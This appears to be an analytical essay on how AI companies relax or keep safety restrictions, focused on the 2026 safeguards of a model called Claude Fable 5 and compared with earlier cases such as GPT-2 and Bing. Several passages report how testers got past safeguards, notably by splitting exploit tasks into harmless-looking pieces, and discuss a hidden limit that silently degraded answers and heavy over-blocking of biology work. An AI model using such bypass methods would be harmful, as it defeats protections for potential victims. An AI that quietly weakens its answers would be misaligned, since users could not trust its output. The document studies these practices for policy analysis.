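These opposing forces fit into one inequality. Let *G* be what users gain in a year if the company lifts a restriction, *D* the damage from a disaster, and *r* the chance that lifting the restriction causes one that year. Society gains from lifting it when *G* is greater than *r* × *D*, or when *r* is below *G*/*D*. The person who decides feels only a share *a* of the gain and a share *b* of the damage, and so lifts the restriction when

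*r* < (*a*/*b*) × (*G*/*D*).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *G* is 100 and *D* is 10,000. The restriction should be lifted once the yearly risk is below 1%. One decision-maker is an official who gets little credit for the gain but a lot of blame for a disaster. The other runs a company that earns much of the gain as revenue and would pay for little of the damage. The numbers in brackets are what each would gain or lose by lifting the restriction.

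| | Society | Blamed official | Commercial company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the gain | 100% | 5% | 40% |
| Share of the damage | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| Lifts the restriction when risk is below | 1% | 0.1% | 4% |
| Choice at a risk of 0.3% | Lift (+70) | Keep (−10) | Lift (+37) |
| Choice at a risk of 2% | Keep (−100) | Keep (−95) | Lift (+20) |

The official is too strict at a risk of 0.3%, and the company is too loose at 2%, though neither has misjudged the risk. Their choices depend only on the ratio between the share of the gain and the share of the damage that each feels, so someone who felt 5% of both would make the same choice as society.

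If blocked customers also move other work, worth 60 to the company, to a rival, lifting the restriction is worth 100 to the company instead of 40, and the company will lift it at any risk below 10%. Society gains nothing when that other work stays with the company instead of going to a rival, so society's limit stays at 1%. If the rival already offers the blocked service, the restriction prevents less damage, but lifting it also brings less benefit, because users can get the service elsewhere. If both fall by half, society's limit is still 1%.

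A company can match either column of the table. A safety team that would have to answer for an attack may behave like the official, while a sales team behaves like the company. A government that can take a model off the market, as the US government in effect did with Fable 5 in June, makes the company bear more of the damage and so pushes it to be stricter.

### What each account predicts

Suppose better classifiers gradually reduce the risk from 5% to 0.05%. The company and the official both eventually lift the restriction, but the company does it too early and the official too late. The fact that a restriction was lifted is therefore poor evidence of why. The timing, what the company loosened first, and what it measured beforehand are more informative.

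| Account | When loosening comes | What loosens first |
|---|---|---|
| The company follows the evidence | After tests show lower risk, and not if they show higher risk | Whatever carries the least risk for the benefit |
| The company fears blame | Long after the danger has passed, or after organised complaints | Access for vetted users, who can share the blame |
| The company follows revenue | When rivals launch or customers threaten to leave, with or without new evidence | Whatever blocks the most paying customers |
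| The promise mattered only at launch | Slowly or never, once customers have settled in | Whatever outsiders can easily check |

Some observations fit several explanations. Slow loosening in biology could reflect fear of blame, an interest in revenue, since biologists are a small part of the market, or an honest reading of the evidence, since the stakes are high. Quick loosening in biology would be evidence against both fear and simple revenue-seeking. Quick loosening in coding, where many more customers are at stake, is much weaker evidence of the company's motives.

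In Carpenter's model, firms that submit many drugs get quicker approvals even from a regulator with no favourites, because the regulator knows them better and is less uncertain about their products. An AI company that loosens safeguards for its largest customers first may likewise be doing so because it knows more about them, rather than because it favours them. That explanation would be more convincing if small applicants who pass the same checks got looser safeguards as quickly.

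### Whether reputation is enough

People can still believe a company's promise without a contract or a law. In the problem Kydland and Prescott describe, a later policymaker has no reason to care about what people expected earlier. Repeated dealings can give a company that reason, because if it breaks one promise, customers will be harder to persuade at the next launch.

Suppose a company gains 30 by breaking a promise, then loses 10 at every later launch because people trust it less. If it values each launch at 80% of the one before, its future losses are 8 + 6.4 + 5.12 and so on, which add up to 40, so it does better to keep the promise. If it looks only two launches ahead, it counts a loss of 14.4 and breaks the promise. A company that launches a model every few months and expects to stay in business therefore has good reason to keep its word, but it has less reason if it expects the AI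 race to be decided within a year.

Concern for its reputation may also lead a company to keep the wrong promise. According to Asterisk, the share of Americans who thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006, after the agency had been slow to act on evidence that the painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks and strokes. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, yet the agency's reputation then fell sharply as the vaccines became a political issue. An AI company likewise has one reputation with customers, who want it to loosen its restrictions, and another with governments, which may care more that it avoids a disaster.

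Above all, customers need to be able to tell when a company has broken a promise. Anthropic promised to narrow its classifiers "as soon as possible". If a biologist's questions were still blocked a year later, the biologist could complain that the company was slow but could not prove that it had broken its promise.

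## The case of Claude Fable 5, June to November 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a promise to narrow its safeguards. It tightened them in July, then loosened them in August, September and November. By November, users encountered far fewer blocks than at launch, but professional biologists still could not use the public model for most of their research.

### What the launch restricted

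Fable 5's new safeguards covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and distillation, which means training a competing model on another model's answers. Anthropic reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. According to the system card, flagged requests in Anthropic's apps went to Opus 4.8 instead, but developers using the company's API got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback themselves.

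The biology restriction was the broadest, and Anthropic had test results to support it. In one exercise, six biologists each worked with an expert in language models and with Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, to plan how to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and two of the three teams without a specialist outperformed every team with one. The teams had 16 hours, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools.

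Six teams is a small sample, and a good plan on paper may fail in a laboratory. Anthropic concluded that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, but was much less sure of this than it had been for earlier models. That uncertainty gave the company some reason to block too much while it learned more.

Users complained about how much Claude Fable 5 blocked. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi thought Fable was obviously the best model available, but called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad.

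### The hidden limit on AI development

The loudest protest was about the hidden limit on frontier AI development, which affected very few requests. The limit covered work such as designing AI chips or writing the software that spreads a model's training across many machines. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison drew attention to the passage about it in the original system card.

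Critics objected that users could mistake a deliberately weakened answer for an ordinary model failure. A researcher who got bad training code from Fable would not know whether to rephrase the question, check her own work or switch to another model. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the secrecy "appalling". Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had defended the limit as a way to avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms of service.

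Anthropic gave in within two days. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", in a statement that Willison reproduces, and revised the system card on 11 June, but it kept the restriction itself. Biologists waited two months for the first easing of their restrictions, though the comparison is a little unfair because showing users a notice is much easier than training a finer classifier. Still, Anthropic acted quickly when the complaint threatened its reputation for honesty.

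It is unclear whether the limit still applies. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the November model, describes safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry but does not mention AI development. This omission is only weak evidence that Anthropic dropped the limit, because the page doesn't mention distillation either, and Anthropic would have little reason to start letting competitors copy its model. Because the fallback became visible in June, users who work on frontier models should be able to check by asking Fable for help and seeing whether a notice appears.

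### Export controls and a stricter classifier

US export controls took Fable 5 off the market on 12 June, after a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards. The researchers had mainly got the model to find vulnerabilities, but in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and two OpenAI models, and all eight completed it. If that result is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

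Anthropic wanted its model back, so it was not a neutral judge. However, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the incident and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Mythos 5, the less restricted model, came back first. On 26 June the government approved its return to a set of US organisations, four days before it lifted the controls altogether. Officials presumably worried less about a few known users having a powerful model than about anyone being able to try to jailbreak a restricted one.

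When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it was stricter than at launch because the new classifier flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic did not publish how many more. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, recalls that many users thought the model had become less intelligent. An outside benchmarking firm took a day to show that the model was the same and a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's notices should have made the switch obvious, but people may overlook a notice in the middle of a long coding job.

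Pressure to avoid blame explains Anthropic's decision to add the block better than evidence of danger does. The company's own tests suggested that the technique was not dangerous, but the government had just shown that it could take the model off the market, and a stricter classifier was a small concession to get it back.

### The biology update in August

Anthropic loosened the biology restriction on 7 August, 59 days after launch. It said that Fable 5 would fall back to a weaker model far less often when users asked about symptoms, laboratory results or biology they were studying, and that doctors and other health professionals would get more help with clinical tasks. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

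To make the change, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier. This took several weeks, consistent with the company's estimate of how long waiting for a finer classifier would have delayed the launch.

Anthropic credited the 85% fall in biology fallbacks to a more accurate classifier, but that is probably only part of the explanation. At launch, Anthropic deliberately sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, so the classifier was working as intended when it blocked a question about a blood test. Allowing that question in August meant narrowing the prohibited category. Anthropic may also have reduced its safety margin, and it did not say how much of the fall came from each change.

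It made sense for Anthropic to start with everyday health questions, because many people ask them and the answers are of little use to someone building a weapon. Restrictions on professional research are harder to relax. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that blocks requests about isolating toxins would also block that work.

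The order in which Anthropic loosened its restrictions is therefore consistent with weighing danger against benefit, but also with trying to please as many customers as possible, since far more people have blood tests than design drugs.

### Fable 5.1 reverses part of the July tightening

On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and let every user use it to search source code for vulnerabilities. Its policy now also allowed the model to write inputs that demonstrate a flaw but fall short of a working exploit. In June, the Amazon researchers had needed a jailbreak to get similar help, and Anthropic had spent part of that month training a classifier to stop them.

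Test results in the system card support this relaxation. Anthropic asked its models, running without safeguards, to find and exploit flaws in open-source software, starting from about 830 entry points.

| Model | Trials in which it found a flaw | Targets on which it took full control |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |

The new model was no better at finding flaws than Opus 5, which was already on sale and allowed such searches, so letting Fable 5.1 search too gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. The new model was much better at turning flaws into attacks, and Anthropic kept that blocked. In another test, Mythos 5.1 built working exploits for Firefox in 245 of 250 attempts, up from 221 for Mythos 5. Anthropic said it chose a wider safety margin because of this growing ability.

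In June, Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, which was already much of the case for the relaxation. Users waited another two months for it. The export controls appear to have caused the delay, although Anthropic may also have needed the time to train its classifier to distinguish finding a flaw from exploiting it.

Axios reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. If Anthropic measured this reduction from the stricter July version, part of it only reversed the July tightening. For example, if the classifier intervened 100 times at launch and 150 times in July (both invented numbers), a 60% reduction from July would leave 60 interventions, only 40% fewer than at launch. Anthropic said in the system card that Fable 5.1 would produce significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch,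 so reversing the July tightening cannot account for the whole reduction.

Anthropic also announced 85% fewer interventions for medical and biology questions, although according to the system card, Fable 5.1 had the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. The 85% was almost certainly the August improvement announced again, so adding up the announcements would count it twice.

Developers still had reason to complain. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. According to paddo, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computing tasks, because Fable's cybersecurity classifiers interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

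### Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. In early testing, it recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If other subjects added very few blocks, cybersecurity must have accounted for roughly three quarters of the Fable 5.1 total, so the restriction that Anthropic loosened most was also the one that had interrupted users most.

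Together, Anthropic's announcements imply a large drop in blocks since June. For every 100 cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5, the same users would have met 40 with Fable 5.1 and 16 with Fable 5.2. In biology, 100 blocks at launch would have become 15 after the August update and 9 in November. These totals are rough because Anthropic measured each step on different traffic and did not always count the same thing, such as fallbacks in its own testing in one case and interventions per session in another.

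Fable 5.2 still blocked penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. Blocked cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8, as they had in June, even though Anthropic had since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

The safeguards may have become less disruptive in other areas. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, against 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. This gap is much smaller than the one paddo described, but it comes from a different test.

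The danger also changed, because Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of a set of known vulnerabilities, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. In September, Anthropic could point out that its new model was no better at finding flaws than one already on sale. That was less true by November, though the gap was still modest, since Opus 5.5 without safeguards found 81.3%. Pogorelec does not list vulnerability searches among the things Fable 5.2 blocks, so Anthropic apparently still allowed them. That decision may still be right, since defenders also benefit from a better search tool, but the September test results no longer justify it by themselves.

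### The two verification programmes

At launch, Anthropic promised wider trusted access. It now runs the Cyber Verification Program for security teams and the Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists.

Biologists were the first to get an access programme. In June, Anthropic said that some biomedical researchers and companies would be able to join "in the coming weeks", starting with a small number. By 1 September, it was offering vetted individuals and organisations access to Mythos 5.1 through the Life Sciences program. Anthropic had talked in June of removing the biology and chemistry safeguards for these users, but the finished programme instead gives them "a refined set of safeguards" that allows more biology work.

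Security teams waited longer for the strongest model. In June, Anthropic hoped to open Mythos 5 "soon" to teams beyond its existing partners. In September, the Cyber program still offered the weaker Opus 5, with Mythos 5.1 to follow. By November, it covered Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, along with recent Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic therefore followed through on this too, within about five months.

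Companies can also get some of the benefit without verification. Any customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Claude Security, a product that runs on Mythos, scans the customer's code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. Anthropic relies less here on knowing the user and more on limiting what the user can do, because a customer who can only request a scan cannot easily tell the model to attack someone. But the product is open only to paying businesses, so a volunteer who maintains free software has to apply to the Cyber program or make do with Fable.

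### What Anthropic published about missed harmful requests

All of these changes affected how often harmless users were blocked. For most of the changes, Anthropic published much less about the harmful requests that got through.

| Date (2026) | Change | Kind | Published evidence on missed harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June | Hidden limit on AI development becomes visible | Not a relaxation | No figure |
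| 1 July | New cybersecurity classifier | Tightening | Stops the reported bypass in over 99% of cases |
| 7 August | Biology update | More accurate classifier and narrower category, perhaps a smaller margin | A statement that it still "generally" triggers |
| By 1 September | Life Sciences program | Trusted access | Public classifier unchanged |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Replacement, with a narrower cybersecurity category, a more accurate classifier and a wider margin | Top score on a set of harmful cybersecurity requests, plus attack tests |
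| By November | Mythos joins the Cyber program | Trusted access | Public classifier unchanged |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Replacement, other kinds unclear | A statement that the safeguards are as robust as before |

Earlier tests provide a baseline for comparison. Before the June launch, one outside tester sent Fable 5 harmful cybersecurity requests, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. A bug bounty, in which Anthropic paid people to look for weaknesses, found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

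Of the later steps, Fable 5.1 has the best evidence behind it. Its classifiers got the top score, but how reassuring that is depends on how many harmful examples Anthropic tested them on. A classifier that catches all of 300 harmful examples could still have a true miss rate as high as about 1%. Anthropic also tested the model with an automated attacker, which had up to 400 attempts at each task, and found Fable 5.1 about as resistant as Fable 5.

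Outside testers found a weakness that this kind of score would miss. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce known attacks. It reported 11 possible breaks, one of which was permitted work. In the other ten, the testers had divided the task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, without giving Fable the overall aim. Four of these sessions produced a working exploit, but in each one a less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results on their own. If so, the breaks did little damage, but they show that a classifier that blocks every openly harmful request can still allow a harmful task when it is split into parts that look harmless.

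According to the system card, Fable 5.1 gave a harmful response to 5.3% of harmful test requests when run without classifiers or any standing instructions from Anthropic, up from 3.1% for Fable 5. The test covered 16 subjects, and questions about illegal drugs account for most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The underlying model also did worse than Mythos 5 in longer conversations about biological weapons. With the standing instructions used in Anthropic's own app, the rate for single requests was about 0.5% for both Fable models. The trained refusals had become slightly weaker, so preventing harmful responses depended more on the other safeguards.

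The evidence is weakest for biology, where mistakes could do the most harm. The September system card has a section on how well the cybersecurity safeguards cover harmful requests, but no matching section for biology. Outsiders therefore have to rely on Anthropic's statement that the August classifier catches as many dangerous requests as the old one did. An overall miss rate would not reveal which questions get through, and Anthropic reported one for cybersecurity, although it might worry that publishing one for biology would encourage attackers.

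## What happened to other restrictions at AI companies

Anthropic loosened some of Fable 5's restrictions within five months, but one model is weak evidence of how AI companies usually behave. Since at least 2019, companies have restricted AI products and suggested they would loosen the limits later, with mixed results.

| Restriction | What the company promised | What happened | Reason given | Evidence published |
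|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Loosened** | | | | |
| OpenAI withholds the full GPT-2 text model (February 2019) | To discuss the policy again in six months | Larger versions in May and August, full model in November 2019 | Little sign of misuse, small added risk | Survey, misuse and detection results |
| OpenAI blocks photos of real faces in DALL-E 2, an image generator (2022) | To widen access as it learned from use | Allowed on 19 September 2022 | User demand, better filters | No figures |
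| Microsoft caps chats with its Bing search engine at 5 turns (February 2023) | Longer chats, with 100 turns a day "soon" | 6 turns within days, 10 in March, 30 by June 2023 | User demand, better quality | Usage data, nothing on error rates |
| Google stops its Gemini chatbot from making images of people (February 2024) | To bring them back within weeks, after extensive testing | Back for paying users about six months later | Technical improvements | No test results |
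| OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners (26 June 2026) | General release "in the coming weeks" | General release on 9 July 2026 | Government approval | Tests of abilities and safeguards |
| Anthropic blocks most biology and much cybersecurity work in Fable 5 (June 2026) | Narrower classifiers "as soon as possible" | Tightened in July, loosened in August, September and November 2026 | Better classifiers, narrower categories | Fewer blocks, much less on missed harmful requests |
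| **Not loosened** | | | | |
| OpenAI bars erotica in ChatGPT | To allow it for adults in December 2025 | Delayed twice, shelved in March 2026 | Other priorities, then a need for research | Only press reports of internal tests |
| Amazon stops police use of its face recognition (June 2020) | A one-year pause | Extended "until further notice" in May 2021 | None | None |
| **Tightened** | | | | |
| OpenAI limits what ChatGPT tells teenagers (August 2026) | A report on violence prevention in early 2027 | Further limits announced in October 2026 | Safety of teenagers | A count of referrals to police |

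Some of these restrictions came after launch. Microsoft and Google imposed theirs after their products had embarrassed them in public, and Amazon suspended a use it had previously allowed. But a company still has to decide when to relax a restriction, whether it was imposed at launch or later.

### GPT-2, released in four steps

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text, but released only a version less than a tenth of the size. It withheld the full model because it worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the decision an experiment. The company said it would discuss the policy publicly again in six months, but did not promise to release the full model.

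In May, OpenAI released a second, larger version and listed the factors it had considered, including how easily people could get coherent text from each size of model, how soon others would build the same thing, and how much demand there was for good uses. It gave no thresholds for any of these.

The six-month discussion came on time, in August, along with a third version of the model. OpenAI planned to release the full model in a few months unless its partners' research or malicious use of the third version changed its mind. OpenAI followed unusually good practice by telling outsiders what could stop the next release, though it didn't say how much misuse would be enough. It released the full model in November.

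The evidence by then was mixed. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10, and the full model scored 6.91, compared with 6.72 for the third version. OpenAI said the small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda. Software also still could not reliably recognise the model's output. OpenAI had estimated in August that a usable detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, and in November its own detector was about 95% accurate.

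A detector that is right 95% of the time can still be wrong about most of the articles it flags. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written, and that a detector judges 95% of each kind correctly. It will correctly flag 95 machine-written articles and wrongly flag 495 human-written ones. OpenAI acknowledged that its detector wasn't good enough to use alone, but still released the model. This broke no promise, because OpenAI had never made good detection a condition of release. The weakness of listing factors without thresholds is that a company can find one of them unfavourable and carry on.

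OpenAI also relied on having seen almost no misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company monitored public forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, which had declined by May, among people who seemed to understand little about the technology. The report notes that this method would probably miss a government or a sophisticated criminal group, so the absence of misuse on public forums is decent evidence only about amateurs.

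The better argument for release was that withholding the model no longer prevented much harm. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues mention a group at Brown University that published a similar model, partly to prove that it could be done. An attacker could use another model instead, so the harm *H* in the earlier inequality had shrunk.

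I would put less weight on the credibility scores. OpenAI compared the full model with the version just before it and found a rise of 0.19 points, but the rise since the second version was 0.84. If a company compares each version only with the previous one, the total increase can become large without any single increase looking large. OpenAI also could not reverse the release, because anyone could download GPT-2 and keep a copy.

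Some researchers thought OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 was overdone. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual release but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted", as MIT Technology Review reported. His own institute had released a similar model in stages, so he was not against caution in general. If GPT-2 was never very dangerous, releasing it risked little, and the case doesn't tell us much about how OpenAI would behave with a dangerous model. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, offered a partial reply when he said that the field would need historical examples of handling high-stakes research and that OpenAI was making one.

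A staged release also depends on the company keeping control of the model between stages. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. It first offered access through its own servers, planning to release the model itself later. Someone leaked the model 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Faces, long chats and pictures of people

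Three consumer products lost restrictions more quickly than GPT-2, and with less explanation.

OpenAI was worried about deceptive images when it began previewing DALL-E 2 to a limited group in April 2022, and during the preview it rejected uploads containing realistic faces. On 19 September, it let users edit photos of real people but still required the person's consent. In an email quoted by Gizmodo (2022), OpenAI mentioned users who missed trying out hairstyles on themselves and a reconstructive surgeon who wanted to show patients possible results. It said, without giving figures, that its filters had become better at catching sexual, violent and political images while raising fewer false alarms. Stable Diffusion was by then available with fewer restrictions, so the timing is consistent with OpenAI responding to either better filters or a rival.

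Microsoft launched its AI-assisted Bing in February 2023 without a limit on chat length. After long conversations produced strange and sometimes rude answers, it capped chats at 5 turns (a question and a reply) per session and 50 per day. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that long sessions confused the model, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Users still complained, and within days Microsoft raised the caps to 6 and 60. It said in *The new Bing and Edge* that it intended to restore longer chats and would soon allow 100 turns a day.

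It kept that promise on 24 February, according to Digital Trends (2023), and raised the caps to 10 turns per session and 120 per day on 8 March. By 1 June the caps were 30 and 300 (Okemwa, 2023, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*). This is about the clearest example of staged relaxation in the table. Each step was small, and Microsoft could watch the results and could have reversed any step overnight. But it never published how often the model became confused at 5, 10 or 30 turns, so users could not check an executive's claim of "steady progress with quality of experience".

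Google launched Gemini's image generator in February 2024 with instructions to show a range of people. The model applied them to historical scenes where they made no sense, and it also refused some harmless requests. About three weeks after launch, Google stopped it from making any images of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), a Google executive promised to improve the feature significantly and test it extensively before bringing it back. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he hoped to have it back in the "next couple of weeks, few weeks", according to Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024).

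The relaunch took about six months. Google's *New in Gemini* announced an early version for paying users, in English, which still would not depict minors or produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. The post mentions better evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad results, but gives no scores. Hassabis missed his date by months, but Google may have kept the more important promise. If the tests were still failing in March, Google was right not to relaunch then. Without the scores, people outside Google can't tell whether the delay came from caution or slow work.

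### GPT-5.6 Sol and the executive order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order under which developers could voluntarily give the US government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before wider release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). He had postponed the signing less than two weeks earlier because he worried that such a policy could dull the country's technological edge, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any intention to create a licensing or preclearance system.

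At the government's request, OpenAI began the release of its next model on 26 June with a preview for a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Quartz reports that there were about 20 partners and describes the result as a government-curated access list that went beyond the voluntary framework. OpenAI could presumably have refused, but Fable 5 was off the market under export controls that week, so the company knew the government could keep a model off the market.

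OpenAI promised general release "in the coming weeks" but did not name a test result that would end the preview. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer the center's questions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the approval process involved the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director. He described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. The administration approved a broad release, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

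It is hard to see what anyone learned in those 13 days that would justify the change. OpenAI had published its main safety results on the first day. Sol had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not, in those tests, turned them into a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI had also used over 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search for universal jailbreaks. Twenty trusted partners could report unnecessary blocks but reveal little about attackers. If the review reduced uncertainty, it must have done so mainly through the government's own tests and OpenAI's repairs.

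The general release also removed only the limits on who could use the model. OpenAI kept strict limits on what the model would do. According to IT Brief UK, the company said Sol's cybersecurity safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than before. Like Anthropic's 85% fall in biology fallbacks, that figure doesn't separate attackers from defenders whose requests look "potentially harmful".

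OpenAI kept its promise quickly. I don't think this is much evidence that it keeps promises in general, because keeping this one didn't require it to give anything up. OpenAI wanted to sell the model, and the government was the one holding it back.

### The adult mode that never arrived

In August 2025, Altman told an interviewer he was proud that OpenAI had resisted temptations that might have increased growth, such as a "sex bot avatar". In October he announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports both remarks in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*, along with an objection from businessman Mark Cuban, who didn't believe OpenAI could reliably keep children out.

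This promise was among the most specific in the table, naming a month, a group of users and a kind of content. OpenAI missed the December date and moved the target to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it delayed again, and a spokesperson said the company wanted to work on things that were "a higher priority for more users right now", according to Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026). Later that month it shelved the plan indefinitely and said it would first do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment.

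The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on reporting by the Financial Times, gives a much longer list of reasons:

- OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content. When engineers trained them on it, the models also produced illegal scenarios that proved difficult to filter out.
- The software that guessed users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time.
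- Advisers feared that vulnerable users would form unhealthy attachments to the chatbot.
- Some investors saw a "relatively small upside" for the risk to OpenAI's reputation.
- At least eight lawsuits already alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

The 10% error rate in classifying users by age looks serious. It doesn't distinguish children mistaken for adults from adults mistaken for children, but if it held for both, 100,000 of every million underage users would get through. Still, I doubt that the error rate was decisive by itself, because OpenAI could have asked for proof of age. By October 2026, the company was letting adults it had wrongly classed as teenagers confirm their age through an outside firm. Proof of age would not have stopped the model from producing illegal material or adults from becoming dependent on it, and it would not have ended the lawsuits.

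OpenAI was probably right to keep the restriction, because most of what it learned between October and March was bad news. Its mistake was to announce a date before finding out whether it could lift the restriction safely. Altman had said that OpenAI was confident about separating adults from children, but that confidence was evidently premature.

OpenAI has not clearly revived the plan since. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* reported that the company was still considering an adult content option but had no launch date, and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests.

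### A pause without an end, and stricter rules for teenagers

Amazon stopped letting police use its face recognition software in June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd. Critics had warned for years that false matches could lead to wrongful arrests. Amazon set the pause at one year and hoped that Congress would pass suitable rules in that time. AI Business (2021) noted that Congress passed nothing meaningful. In May 2021, Amazon extended the pause "until further notice", according to *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). Verdict reported that Amazon gave no reason for the extension.

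Amazon had tied its restriction, at least loosely, to the passage of a law, which it did not control and could not bring about by improving its software. When the year ended, Amazon could either let police use the software again without the rules it had asked for, or extend the pause with no predictable end. Extending it was much easier, given how the public felt about police technology at the time.

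OpenAI has meanwhile been adding restrictions for younger users. On 18 August 2026, it launched a version of ChatGPT for people it identifies as aged 13 to 17, with tighter limits on subjects such as self-harm, violence and eating disorders (Elgan, 2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*). Seven weeks later, Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that tests by the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that the new guardrails did not work as promised. Announcements of tighter or looser restrictions need to be checked against how the product behaves.

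At the end of October, OpenAI added further restrictions. ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even when the question looked harmless. It would also give users of every age less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking and even if the detail was easy to find elsewhere (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*).

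With that last rule, OpenAI blocks information that anyone can look up. In cybersecurity, by contrast, Anthropic defended letting Fable 5.1 search for software flaws partly on the grounds that a weaker model on sale could already do it. OpenAI used a similar argument for releasing GPT-2. There may be a good reason for the rule, since a chatbot that reconstructs an attack for someone fixated on violence might do harm that a search engine doesn't. But a company facing lawsuits over deaths would also want the rule whether or not it prevented any deaths.

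### What separates the cases

None of these companies named a measurable trigger, such as a miss rate or a test score at which the restriction would end. So we can't judge from the table whether triggers work, though it does show that companies have managed without them.

Naming a date didn't help much. Altman's December deadline and Amazon's one-year deadline were the most precise, and both passed without any loosening. OpenAI and Microsoft did better with the vaguer "in the coming weeks" and "soon". I wouldn't conclude that precise dates make promises less reliable, because vague promises are harder to break. The six-month deadline for GPT-2 worked better, I suspect because OpenAI had promised to report rather than to loosen, and it could keep that promise whatever it found.

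Companies tended to relax restrictions when there was commercial demand for it. Users pressed for longer Bing chats and for faces in DALL-E, and OpenAI and Anthropic both had strong models they wanted to sell. Users were curious about adult mode, but investors were unenthusiastic. GPT-2 is the exception, since OpenAI gave the model away.

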